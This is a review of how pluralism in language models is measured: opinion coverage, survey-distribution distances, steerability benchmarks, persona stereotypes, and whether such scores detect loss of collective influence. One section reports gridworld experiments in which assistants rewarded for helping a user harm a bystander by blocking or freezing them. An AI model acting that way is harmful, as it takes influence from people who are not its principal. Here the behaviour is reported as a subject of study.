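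They reject the two-cluster description. In their own sample of 750 time metaphors, 80.5% of responses used the river and 13.6% used the weaver. Many rarer images also appeared, and some responses offered several metaphors at once. They then labelled 2,150 responses shared by the original team. The river appeared in 90.2% of these, and anything to do with weaving appeared in 3.3%.

This correction doesn't make the models look more imaginative, since using one metaphor in 90% of responses is, if anything, more uniform than splitting into two clusters. Time was also an unusually favourable example for finding uniformity, because responses about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is a very old metaphor for time, so people given the same request might often choose it too.

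The case for fixing the problem in training was also weak. Jiang and colleagues had tried only one remedy that leaves the model unchanged, the sampling method behind the top row of the table, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that this method increases diversity. Schaeffer's team tried rewording the request instead. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one embedding-based measure of diversity from 13.8 to 44.8.

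The number of different ideas barely changed, though. Based on a language model's labels, the effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of responses fell, but the labeller also failed to classify about twice as many responses as before, so the fall is hard to interpret. This is probably the most important result in the re-evaluation for anyone hoping to use these scores, because a diversity score can triple while the ideas stay much the same.

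Schaeffer and colleagues called a matched set of human responses the most valuable next step. They had run a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human responses with those of 23 models in 13 languages. People's responses to the same prompts had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for responses from different models and 0.857 for repeated responses from one model.

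The fair comparison is of how similar different models' texts are to each other with how similar different people's are, and that gap is about 0.09. This is much smaller than the original study's gap between 0.8 and 0.1, but it supports the view that models are more alike than people are. The gap measures similarity of text, and nobody has yet counted how many ideas it amounts to.

### Inputs, and who chooses the views

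All these scores are computed from text and, in some cases, people's reactions to text:

| Score | What goes in | Who fixes the set of views |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonScore | One answer per question, with ratings and votes from participants | A paid sample of US residents, through their votes |
| PLURALEVAL | A list of opinions from the model, and Reddit comments | Whoever commented in the thread |
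| Training reward for coverage | A list of perspectives from the model, and a reference list | A language model, with human reviewers |
| Embedding similarity | Many responses to the same request | Nobody, as there is no set |

In every row, researchers choose the questions, the population, the threshold and the clustering method, and these choices can exclude a view before any model has answered. OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question, so a view held by one American in fifty would have had about one supporter in the sample, hardly enough to form a group. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform.

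Fu and colleagues used the reference list furthest from public opinion. Its perspectives come from a dataset that a language model wrote and people later reviewed. The team then had a model add perspectives to any situation with fewer than five, so a question on which people hold only three views would still get at least five. A model trained on this list learns to cover another model's predictions of what people might say.

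*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes a method that estimates the space of human responses from a sample of them, without a predefined list of groups or opinions, and then looks for regions that models miss. This gives researchers less discretion, though someone still has to choose whose responses go into the sample.

Wu and Bodhwani searched the literature up to October 2026 and found only four papers that tested coverage against the views of a defined group. All four used a general population, and none measured coverage separately for countries or subgroups. An answer can therefore score well even if it leaves out most of the views held within one religious minority, for example.

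The set of views can also change while the model stays the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have to keep up with public debate. If the 5% of residents who want to reopen streets to cars give up and stop saying so, the next survey will find four groups instead of five, and the chatbot's coverage will rise from 0.4 to 0.5 even though its answer is the same.

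## Measures of match to a population's opinions

Coverage scores mostly ignore how common each view is. To measure distributional pluralism, researchers compare how often a model gives each answer with how often people gave it in a survey, and report the distance between the two sets of percentages. That distance depends heavily on whom the survey counts, when it took place, and how researchers get percentages out of the model.

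### From a survey question to two sets of percentages

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the usual procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced a dataset called OpinionQA. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and worked out what share of respondents chose each option. Some kinds of people answer polls less often than others, so pollsters give each respondent a weight. If under-35s make up 40% of a city but only 20% of those who answered, each of their answers counts double. The target share P(y) for an option y is the combined weight of everyone who chose it:

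$$P(y) = \sum_{h \text{ chose } y} w_h \qquad \text{where all the weights } w_h \text{ add up to } 1$$

Researchers usually exclude people without an opinion at this stage. Santurkar and colleagues handle refusals separately, and other benchmarks discard "don't know" answers. If a third of residents have never thought about car-free streets, the 50/30/20 split describes only the other two thirds.

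Researchers have three common ways of getting percentages from a model to compare with a population's. The first uses the probability that a model assigns to every possible next token, or small piece of text, before writing it. Researchers can label the options A, B and C and read off the probabilities of those letters. The second is to collect many answers from the model and count how often it chooses each option. The third is to ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

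A stated estimate of this kind measures what a model can report about public opinion, not how often the model itself gives each answer. A chatbot could correctly state that residents split 50/30/20 and still argue for broad expansion every time a resident asks for advice.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance

The simplest distance is total variation. If P is the people's shares and Q is the model's, then

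$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of a chatbot's answers that would have to change to match the population's opinions. Suppose 50% of a population favors broad expansion, 30% favors exemptions and 20% favors current access, while a chatbot argues for these positions in 80%, 15% and 5% of its answers. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points. Half of their total is 30 points, so the distance is 0.30.

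The Jensen–Shannon measure compares each set of shares with M, the average of the two:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Both run from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. The chatbot's divergence is 0.08, but its distance is 0.28. Wu and Bodhwani sensibly ask researchers to report which measure they used and the base of the logarithm.

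The two distances can disagree about which model is better:

| Model's answers (expand / exempt / keep) | Total variation from 50/30/20 | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Equal thirds | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The second model never argues for current access, which a fifth of residents favour. Total variation still ranks it above the first model, while the Jensen–Shannon distance penalises the missing answer more heavily. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would score better than both models, although it could do this by picking at random.

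Neither distance accounts for the order of the options. Exemptions are a compromise between the other two positions, so mistaking someone who wants broad expansion for someone who wants exemptions seems a smaller error than mistaking them for a defender of current access. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves along the scale.

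### Whose opinions set the target

Changing the reference population can completely change a model's score, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 40% of the city's residents are under 35 and split 80/15/5, while the rest split 30/40/30. Together they produce the city's overall 50/30/20 split. The chatbot that answers 80/15/5 is 0.30 away from the city as a whole, 0.50 away from older residents, and 0 away from younger ones. A developer who wants a good score could choose younger residents as the reference population. Whether to count commuters from outside the city is a similar choice that can't be settled mathematically.

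Using the whole city as the reference avoids favouring one age group but can hide errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size and a question with two options:

| | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A | Everyone choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's version of them | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model gets both groups backwards, and the errors cancel out exactly.

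This example is hypothetical, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a milder version of the problem in real data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, four models answered American and international survey questions as people with given demographic traits. The models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well but greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

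Scoring each group separately would expose such errors, but survey results for small groups are imprecise. If only 50 people in a group answered the streets question and the group's true split is 50/30/20, sampling error alone would put the survey's percentages about 0.08 from the truth on average, so a perfect model would appear to be wrong by that much.

A model can match every group's answers to every question without reproducing how those answers are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that a model might get the support for two policies right but miss that supporters of one mostly oppose the other. They compared two ways of making a small model imitate ten demographic groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Training the model on text from each group matched people's answers to individual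 questions more closely. Describing the group in the prompt reproduced the correlations between answers slightly better, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

### What the studies have found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found that the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Tuning on human feedback made the match worse. One tuned OpenAI model put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. The researchers called their dataset, OpinionQA, a probe for such failures and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, since matching the public exactly isn't always desirable.

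Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from international surveys, and the score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and a country's. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, was closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It also put far too much probability on a single answer. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

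Both studies used token probabilities, which probably made the models look worse than other methods would have. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, where models had to match the views of groups such as Republicans or women. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4, with two simple baselines:

| Source of the percentages | Average total variation |
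|---|---|
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, thirty answers written in a row | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, stated estimate | 0.23 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.36 |
| Everything on the most popular option | 0.71 |

The same model does much worse than equal shares under one method and clearly better under another. Much of the problem with token probabilities is that they are too extreme, since rescaling them to be more even lowered GPT-4's figure to 0.27.

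Having a model play one respondent at a time also understates disagreement. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using a small OpenAI model to predict a group's answers to 84 American policy questions. The model either answered twenty times as a member of the group or stated the group's percentages once. The stated percentages were closer to the real ones in 77% of cases, and the simulated respondents agreed with one another far more than real people do.

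Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 45 models through 20 datasets in *SimBench*. They score a model by how much closer it gets to people's answers than equal shares would:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P,Q)}{\text{TV}(P,\text{equal shares})}\right)$$

On this formula, the chatbot that answers 80/15/5 scores −80, because its answers are 1.8 times as far from residents' answers as an even three-way split is. The benchmark instead divides by an average over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Tuning models to follow instructions raised their scores on questions where people mostly agree but lowered them on questions where people are divided, which is where a measure of pluralism matters most.

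Hu and colleagues also found that larger models within a family did better, but general progress in AI hasn't made models match people's answers reliably. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had models simulate the participants in social science experiments. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, matched the spread of people's answers less well than a much smaller open model. In one experiment, their simulated participants showed no variation within each condition. A model trained specifically to predict human behaviour had an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding if larger models estimate public opinion more accurately but converge on one answer when they simulate individuals. Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state percentages, so their test would reward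 accurate estimates without revealing the convergence.

### Open-ended answers

Most conversations with a chatbot aren't multiple choice. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, proposed a measure for free text, and Yang, Wenger and So (2026) give the full method in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They represent each response as a point (an embedding), with similar texts close together, and draw a neighbourhood of fixed radius around each human response. Coverage is the share of human responses with at least one model response in their neighbourhood. The in-boundary rate is the share of model responses that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one human response.

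One task asks for unusual uses of a rope. Suppose four people each suggest one use: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. The model's responses are close to three of the four human responses, so its coverage is 0.75. Two of its three responses are close to a human one.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models on rope-style questions, a word-association task and Harry Potter fan fiction. At the more random of two settings, the models covered between 50% and 55% of human responses on average. A second group of people of the same size covered about 89% of the first group's responses. The models fell furthest behind on the most unusual human responses. The models are fairly small and old, so the comparison with people is more informative than the exact figures.

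The researchers present this as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it is a coverage score that gives common human responses more weight. It barely depends on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 98 answers for broad expansion, one for exemptions and one for current access. If each camp's answers are close together, the chatbot gets a perfect score on both measures, although its total variation distance from residents is 0.48.

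### How much depends on the questions

A match score might also depend on wording and format. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options. Estimates that models state as percentages seem more stable. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found correlations above 0.96 between the percentages models stated under original and altered prompts, according to a 2026 study of cultural change by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp.

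Changing the type of question can matter much more. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models on Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and on 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026. On Smartvote, the answers of 66 models were broadly centre-left compared with those of 184 members of parliament. For the referenda, nine leading models received the official summary of each proposal and had to answer yes or no, though Barmettler left one out because it refused so often.

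The eight remaining models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Caution may partly explain this. xAI's model rejected 94% of the proposals and Mistral's rejected 83%, each at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Swiss left-wing parties tend to recommend change, so a model that usually rejects change will look less left-wing on a ballot. The contrast between abstract and concrete questions is also imprecise, since the questionnaire includes items as specific as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Even so, a researcher who used only the questionnaire or only the ballot proposals would misjudge whom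 the models resemble on the other set. Answers also varied with the language of the question. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the votes, compared with 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 also took the winning side in 47 of the 48 referenda. Agreement with the majority is an incomplete measure of match to the Swiss public, because the losing side received between 16% and almost 50% of the vote each time, and a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves all those voters out. Barmettler also warns that the models' training data may include the results of some referenda.

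### A snapshot or a moving target

Each of these studies compares a model with opinions surveyed at a particular time. Suppose the car-free streets turn out to be bad for deliveries and residents move from 50/30/20 to 35/30/35. A chatbot that still answers 50/30/20 is now 0.15 away from them, but it keeps its perfect score until someone repeats the survey and updates the benchmark. A model can therefore match one survey without tracking opinion, which requires its answers to change when people's do.

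Some recent benchmarks test whether models can reproduce past changes in opinion. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) built *ChronoCulture* from 10,360 pairs of survey results, each covering the same question in the same country in two different years. Six models estimated the percentages for both years. Where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's estimates were closer to the result from just one of the two years in 80% to 87% of cases. Each estimate was closest to the result from its own year in only 9% to 15%. The models did particularly badly on democracy. They got both years roughly right for 71% of questions on which opinion had been stable, but for only 17% of those on which it had shifted a lot.

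A benchmark that checks only the most popular answer would miss most shifts in opinion. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, call the two abilities "snapshot alignment" and "change alignment". They placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to do the same. The models put most countries near their latest surveyed position. But when the prompt gave no year, their answers best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. These figures are approximate because the surveys are several years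 apart and the average lag was less than one round.

For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, since most countries moved towards more secular and individualistic values, and a model could score well by shifting every country that way. Only Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed every version of a test of whether the models had the timing right. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases.

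Results are similar for professional opinion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with those in successive editions of a survey of computer security staff. It found a weak match every year and no sign that the models' answers tracked changes in the staff's opinions.

In these tests, models reconstruct past opinion, usually with the year given in the prompt. The tests don't measure whether a chatbot's everyday answers shift as new surveys come in, which is the kind of tracking the city's residents would need. Saha and colleagues used data ending in 2022, and Daryani and colleagues used data ending in 2023. If a country's opinions have kept changing since, the models may be further behind than either study could measure.

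## Measures of steerability

A chatbot that leans towards a broad expansion of car-free streets can still be useful to a resident who disagrees, provided it will argue the resident's side when asked. Researchers measure this steerability by giving a model a perspective and checking whether it gives the answer that perspective implies.

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets out the task formally. The model receives a situation s, a perspective d and a list A of possible answers, and its choice is the answer with the highest probability given both:

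$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(a \mid d, s)$$

Steerability accuracy is the share of questions on which this choice matches an answer key.

The answer key is the difficult part. Suppose a user tells the chatbot to put access for people with limited mobility first. Expansion with exemptions looks like the right answer, but one wheelchair user might prefer streets with no cars at all, and another might depend on being driven to the door. Someone must decide which answer the perspective implies. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses datasets in which people have labelled each response with attributes such as moral values, so testers can request any mix of these attributes. Other benchmarks take their keys from surveys or online communities.

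### STEER-BENCH

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built *STEER-BENCH* from 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities in 19 domains, such as parents and people who don't want children, or Linux and Windows users. For each topic that both communities discussed, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 comments from each side, with the communities' names removed. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions with an answer from each side. It also wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and marked the option each community would pick. This produced about 5,500 multiple-choice questions.

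The researchers tested 13 models in five set-ups. In one, the model saw only the question. In the others, it also saw 12 of the community's answers on other topics, the community's name, 12 of its answers on the same topic, or both the name and the same-topic answers. Same-topic answers helped nearly every model, and adding the name helped Llama and Qwen models further. The two Claude models did best with the name alone.

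The best models scored about 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored above 70% on diet and religion but did worse on music and technology, where communities differ more in taste than in ideology. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81% and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 28%.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, mostly worked worse than putting examples in the prompt. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 60.7% with examples and 56.5% after fine-tuning. Only the smallest Llama model clearly gained, from 34.0% to 37.7%. The researchers suspect that a few hundred examples per community were too few to train on.

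Chen and colleagues also report that human experts reach 81%, which would put the best models 16 points behind. But the comparison is weak because the two tasks differ.

The humans were four volunteers who knew Reddit, and they chose between two options, not four. The body of the paper gives the figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance, not accuracy. If both answers were equally common, it would correspond to raw agreement of about 91%.

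The on-topic set-up may also be too easy. GPT-4o wrote the example answers and the test questions in the same pass, from the same comments, so a model given the examples is partly being tested on reading comprehension. The set-up that gives only a name is a better test of whether a model has learned how a community thinks. In every set-up, the answer key is GPT-4o's interpretation of the comments, which the researchers acknowledge may favour models that resemble GPT-4o.

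### Following a value and speaking for a group

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests steerability on 15,340 health items. In about 12,000 of them, the model has to apply a stated value, such as autonomy, to a situation such as refusing a vaccine. The other 3,388 are survey questions that the model answers on behalf of a demographic group.

A model can be good at one task and mediocre at the other. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the value items right but only 50% of the group questions, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 67% and 61%. These models are old, so the gap between the tasks matters more than the scores.

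Shetty and colleagues also tried Modular Pluralism, a system in which the main model consults one of several smaller models trained on different perspectives. It usually did worse than directly asking the main model to reflect the requested perspective. On the value items, ChatGPT scored 47% with this system and 70% with a one-sentence reminder to reflect the requested value.

The group questions can also hide disagreement within a group. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* uses a definition in which speaking for a group means giving its majority view. The city's older residents split 30/40/30 on car-free streets, so the answer key would probably be exemptions, their most common answer. A model that always chose exemptions would get full marks, although 60% of older residents want something else.

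### Change, direction and fidelity

An instruction can change a model's answers without making them more like the group's. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest measuring how much closer the instruction brings the model to real people. If P₀ is the model's shares without the instruction, P_g its shares with it, H_g the group's real shares and D a distance between them, then

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g)$$

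A positive result means the instruction helped. Suppose the chatbot answers 80/15/5 by default, which is a total variation distance of 0.50 from older residents. Here are four ways it might respond when told to answer as one of them:

| New answers (expand / exempt / keep) | Change from default | Distance from older residents | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 40 / 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
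| 0 / 5 / 95 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The second and third rows correctly shift towards current access, which older residents favour more than the default chatbot does. But both overshoot, and the third ends up further from older residents than with no instruction. The last row has perfect accuracy when the answer key is the group's most common answer, but it also moves away from the group as a whole.

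Some studies measure only whether a model moves in the assigned direction. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models political personas and had them take the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic axis and a social one. One of their measures is the share of items on which the model's most likely answer moves it towards the assigned position. A model that ignored the content would score 0.50. Larger models separated the personas more clearly, but most models did not move towards the authoritarian end when given the authoritarian-left persona. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can follow the questionnaire's scoring key, because the key doesn't come from people who hold these views.

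### Stereotypes

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared models with real members of the groups they were supposed to represent. In the study, 23 open models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. For tuned models, adding a profile made little difference on average, with gains for some groups and losses for others. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its ratings less like those of Black annotators.

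The profiles often produced shifts that the groups' own ratings don't justify. On a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Group's real difference from the average rating | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the first difference, produced the second where people showed almost none, and reversed the third. A positive Δ can also come from correcting a general error rather than from capturing what distinguishes the group. Without a profile, models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most profiles raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the groups' ratings, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group differed from everyone else.

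The prompt's form also affects the results. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that interview-style prompts and names that suggest a person's background led to fewer stereotypes and a closer match to survey answers.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* whether a persona effect measured once will hold elsewhere. They varied 57 attributes, such as age and risk tolerance, in seven families of small open models, before and after tuning. They estimated how much tuning strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

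In two model families, these estimates predicted effects on new questions significantly better than assuming that tuning had scaled every effect equally. Estimates borrowed from another family usually made predictions worse. After one adjustment for overall strength, they predicted less accurately than the equal-scaling assumption in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made old estimates less useful. A steerability result for one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another model or prompt.

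In a separate comparison with American survey data, models got the direction of differences between groups right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas matched people less well. Rescaling the models' probabilities closed most of that gap, but it couldn't correct differences that were in the wrong direction.

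### Whose steering the score measures

Steerability accuracy measures how well one model follows one instruction. If every older resident told the chatbot to argue for exemptions, it might do so for each of them and still recommend broad expansion to everyone else. The developer sets that default recommendation, decides which perspectives the model may adopt, and can change both later. Groups can sometimes shift a model's behaviour by coordinating the data it learns from, but steerability accuracy doesn't measure that power.

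In tests with demographic profiles, the researcher steers the model, not the group the profile describes. When a researcher writes "Black annotator" in a prompt, for example, Black annotators have no say in what the model does with it.

A user's success in steering an AI system can also disadvantage other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms. The assistant serves the manager well but makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise its own work.

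### Bystander disempowerment

Yang and colleagues build on a measure called empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. For person i in state s, with an assistant following policy π, it is the mutual information between the person's next H actions and the state H steps later:

$$E_i^H(s;\pi) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

If someone picks at random among four moves and each leads to a different place, their empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant makes all four moves lead to the same place, their empowerment is zero.

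The researchers add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and call the expected total J. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between this total under a reference assistant and under the trained one:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. The reference in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

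The experiments take place in gridworlds, simple simulations in which agents move between squares. Each 5×5 grid contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Training rewards the assistant either for increasing the user's empowerment or for helping with the user's inferred goal, and the bystander's empowerment never enters the reward. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

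| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rate doesn't rise steadily with the assistant's abilities. The choice of objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large difference in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so freezing the bystander helps. The other assistant's objective already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which leaves less reason to freeze anyone.

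Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on its goal or blocking a narrow passage. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal. This reward weighted the two people equally, though the researchers note that no weighting is obviously correct.

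### What gridworlds can show about society

The experiments show that an assistant can reduce someone's influence without malice, disobedience or instructions to do so. They also show that the outcome depends on what developers reward, since the layouts were the same for both objectives.

The percentages don't measure how often this happens in real life, because they depend on how the researchers generated the layouts and on the random reference assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably do so sometimes, which would make the 27% figure look better than it would in a comparison with no assistant. The published procedure for estimating empowerment also has everyone, including the assistant, move at random after the first step. It therefore measures the bystander's position after the assistant acts more accurately than it measures how the assistant would respond to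 the bystander's next moves.

Empowerment also measures influence rather than control in Pettit's sense, so residents could score highly on it even under the spiteful council.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such losses could add up to gradual disempowerment, but a grid with one bystander can't test this. It has no groups, markets or governments, and the bystander never learns from being blocked. Real bystanders can complain, organise or demand that somebody switch the assistant off. A society's capacity to steer depends in large part on whether those responses work.

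## Whether these scores would register a loss of collective influence

A city can use a pluralism score to detect that its residents are losing their say only if the loss changes the score. This suggests testing whether any proposed measure changes when residents' influence falls but their opinions and the model's outputs stay the same. Holding opinions and outputs constant rules out changes caused by a new survey or a new version of the chatbot.

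A short argument shows why the standard pluralism scores fail this test:

1. Researchers compute each score from a model's outputs and, in most cases, a record of human opinions.
2. Collective influence is a causal relation between what people choose and what happens in their society.
3. That relation can weaken while the outputs and opinions stay as they were.

None of these scores can therefore detect a loss of collective influence by itself. Each score is a function f(M, H) of the model's outputs M and the recorded opinions H. Influence depends on another function, g, which maps what people want to what happens. If g changes but M and H don't, f(M, H) stays the same.

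The claim about inputs follows from Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, which describe all three forms of pluralism in terms of a question, a model's response, and either a set of reasonable answers, a perspective, or a population. They also propose "jury" benchmarks, which model how each member of a chosen group would rate a response and then combine the ratings. These benchmarks do more than most to account for whose opinion counts, but they still use only responses and people's reactions to them.

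### Two years in the city

In year one, 50% of residents favor broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% favor expansion with exemptions, and 20% favor keeping current access. The council follows its residents and expands broadly.

In year two, the council puts an automated system in charge of planning the streets, with the objective of spending as little as possible on road repairs. Streets without cars wear out slowly, so the system keeps closing more streets to cars. Meanwhile, residents have tired of the scheme and now split 20/30/50. The city's chatbot lists all three positions when asked for an overview, argues for any of them on request, and otherwise gives each answer in the same proportions as residents do.

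| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (expand / exempt / keep) | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Chatbot's answers | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0 |
| Steerability accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Who decides | The council, following residents | The planning system |
| What happens | Broad expansion | Broad expansion |

The scores are perfect in both years, although in year two the residents would have got the same streets whatever they wanted. A council that still followed the residents' wishes would have kept current access.

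Residents' opinions change in this example so that the break is visible. Half of them want to keep current access while the car-free network keeps growing, a mismatch anyone could notice with a survey and a street map. The detection test is stricter because it also applies when there is no such mismatch. If residents had stayed at 50/30/20, the planning system would have given them the broad expansion most of them wanted, and the two years would differ only in who decides.

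The scores can also give false alarms. Suppose the council never buys the planning system and changes its policy back to current access after its residents return to that view, but the chatbot's developer forgets to update the chatbot. It still answers 50/30/20, so its distance from residents rises from 0 to 0.30 just after they have changed the city's policy.

### When the model is part of the decision

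Governments can also use language models in policymaking. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (2026) lists four uses: collecting material such as citizens' views, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text.

A model that does one of these jobs helps to cause the outcome, so a change in its outputs can itself change people's influence. The scores could register a loss of influence that happens in this way. This doesn't help them pass the detection test, which holds outputs fixed.

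The best evidence on this comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments from the public. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They report that at least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse comments, and that language models are starting to help citizens write them.

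The comments seem to matter. The researchers matched individual claims in comments to provisions that agencies later changed or added. Agencies adopted the wording of about 11% of the comments matched to changed provisions and rephrased the substance of another 12%. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. A language model assigned these labels, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of the adopted-wording cases they checked. Shared wording is much closer to evidence of influence than anything in a pluralism benchmark, though it doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, since the agency may have already planned it.

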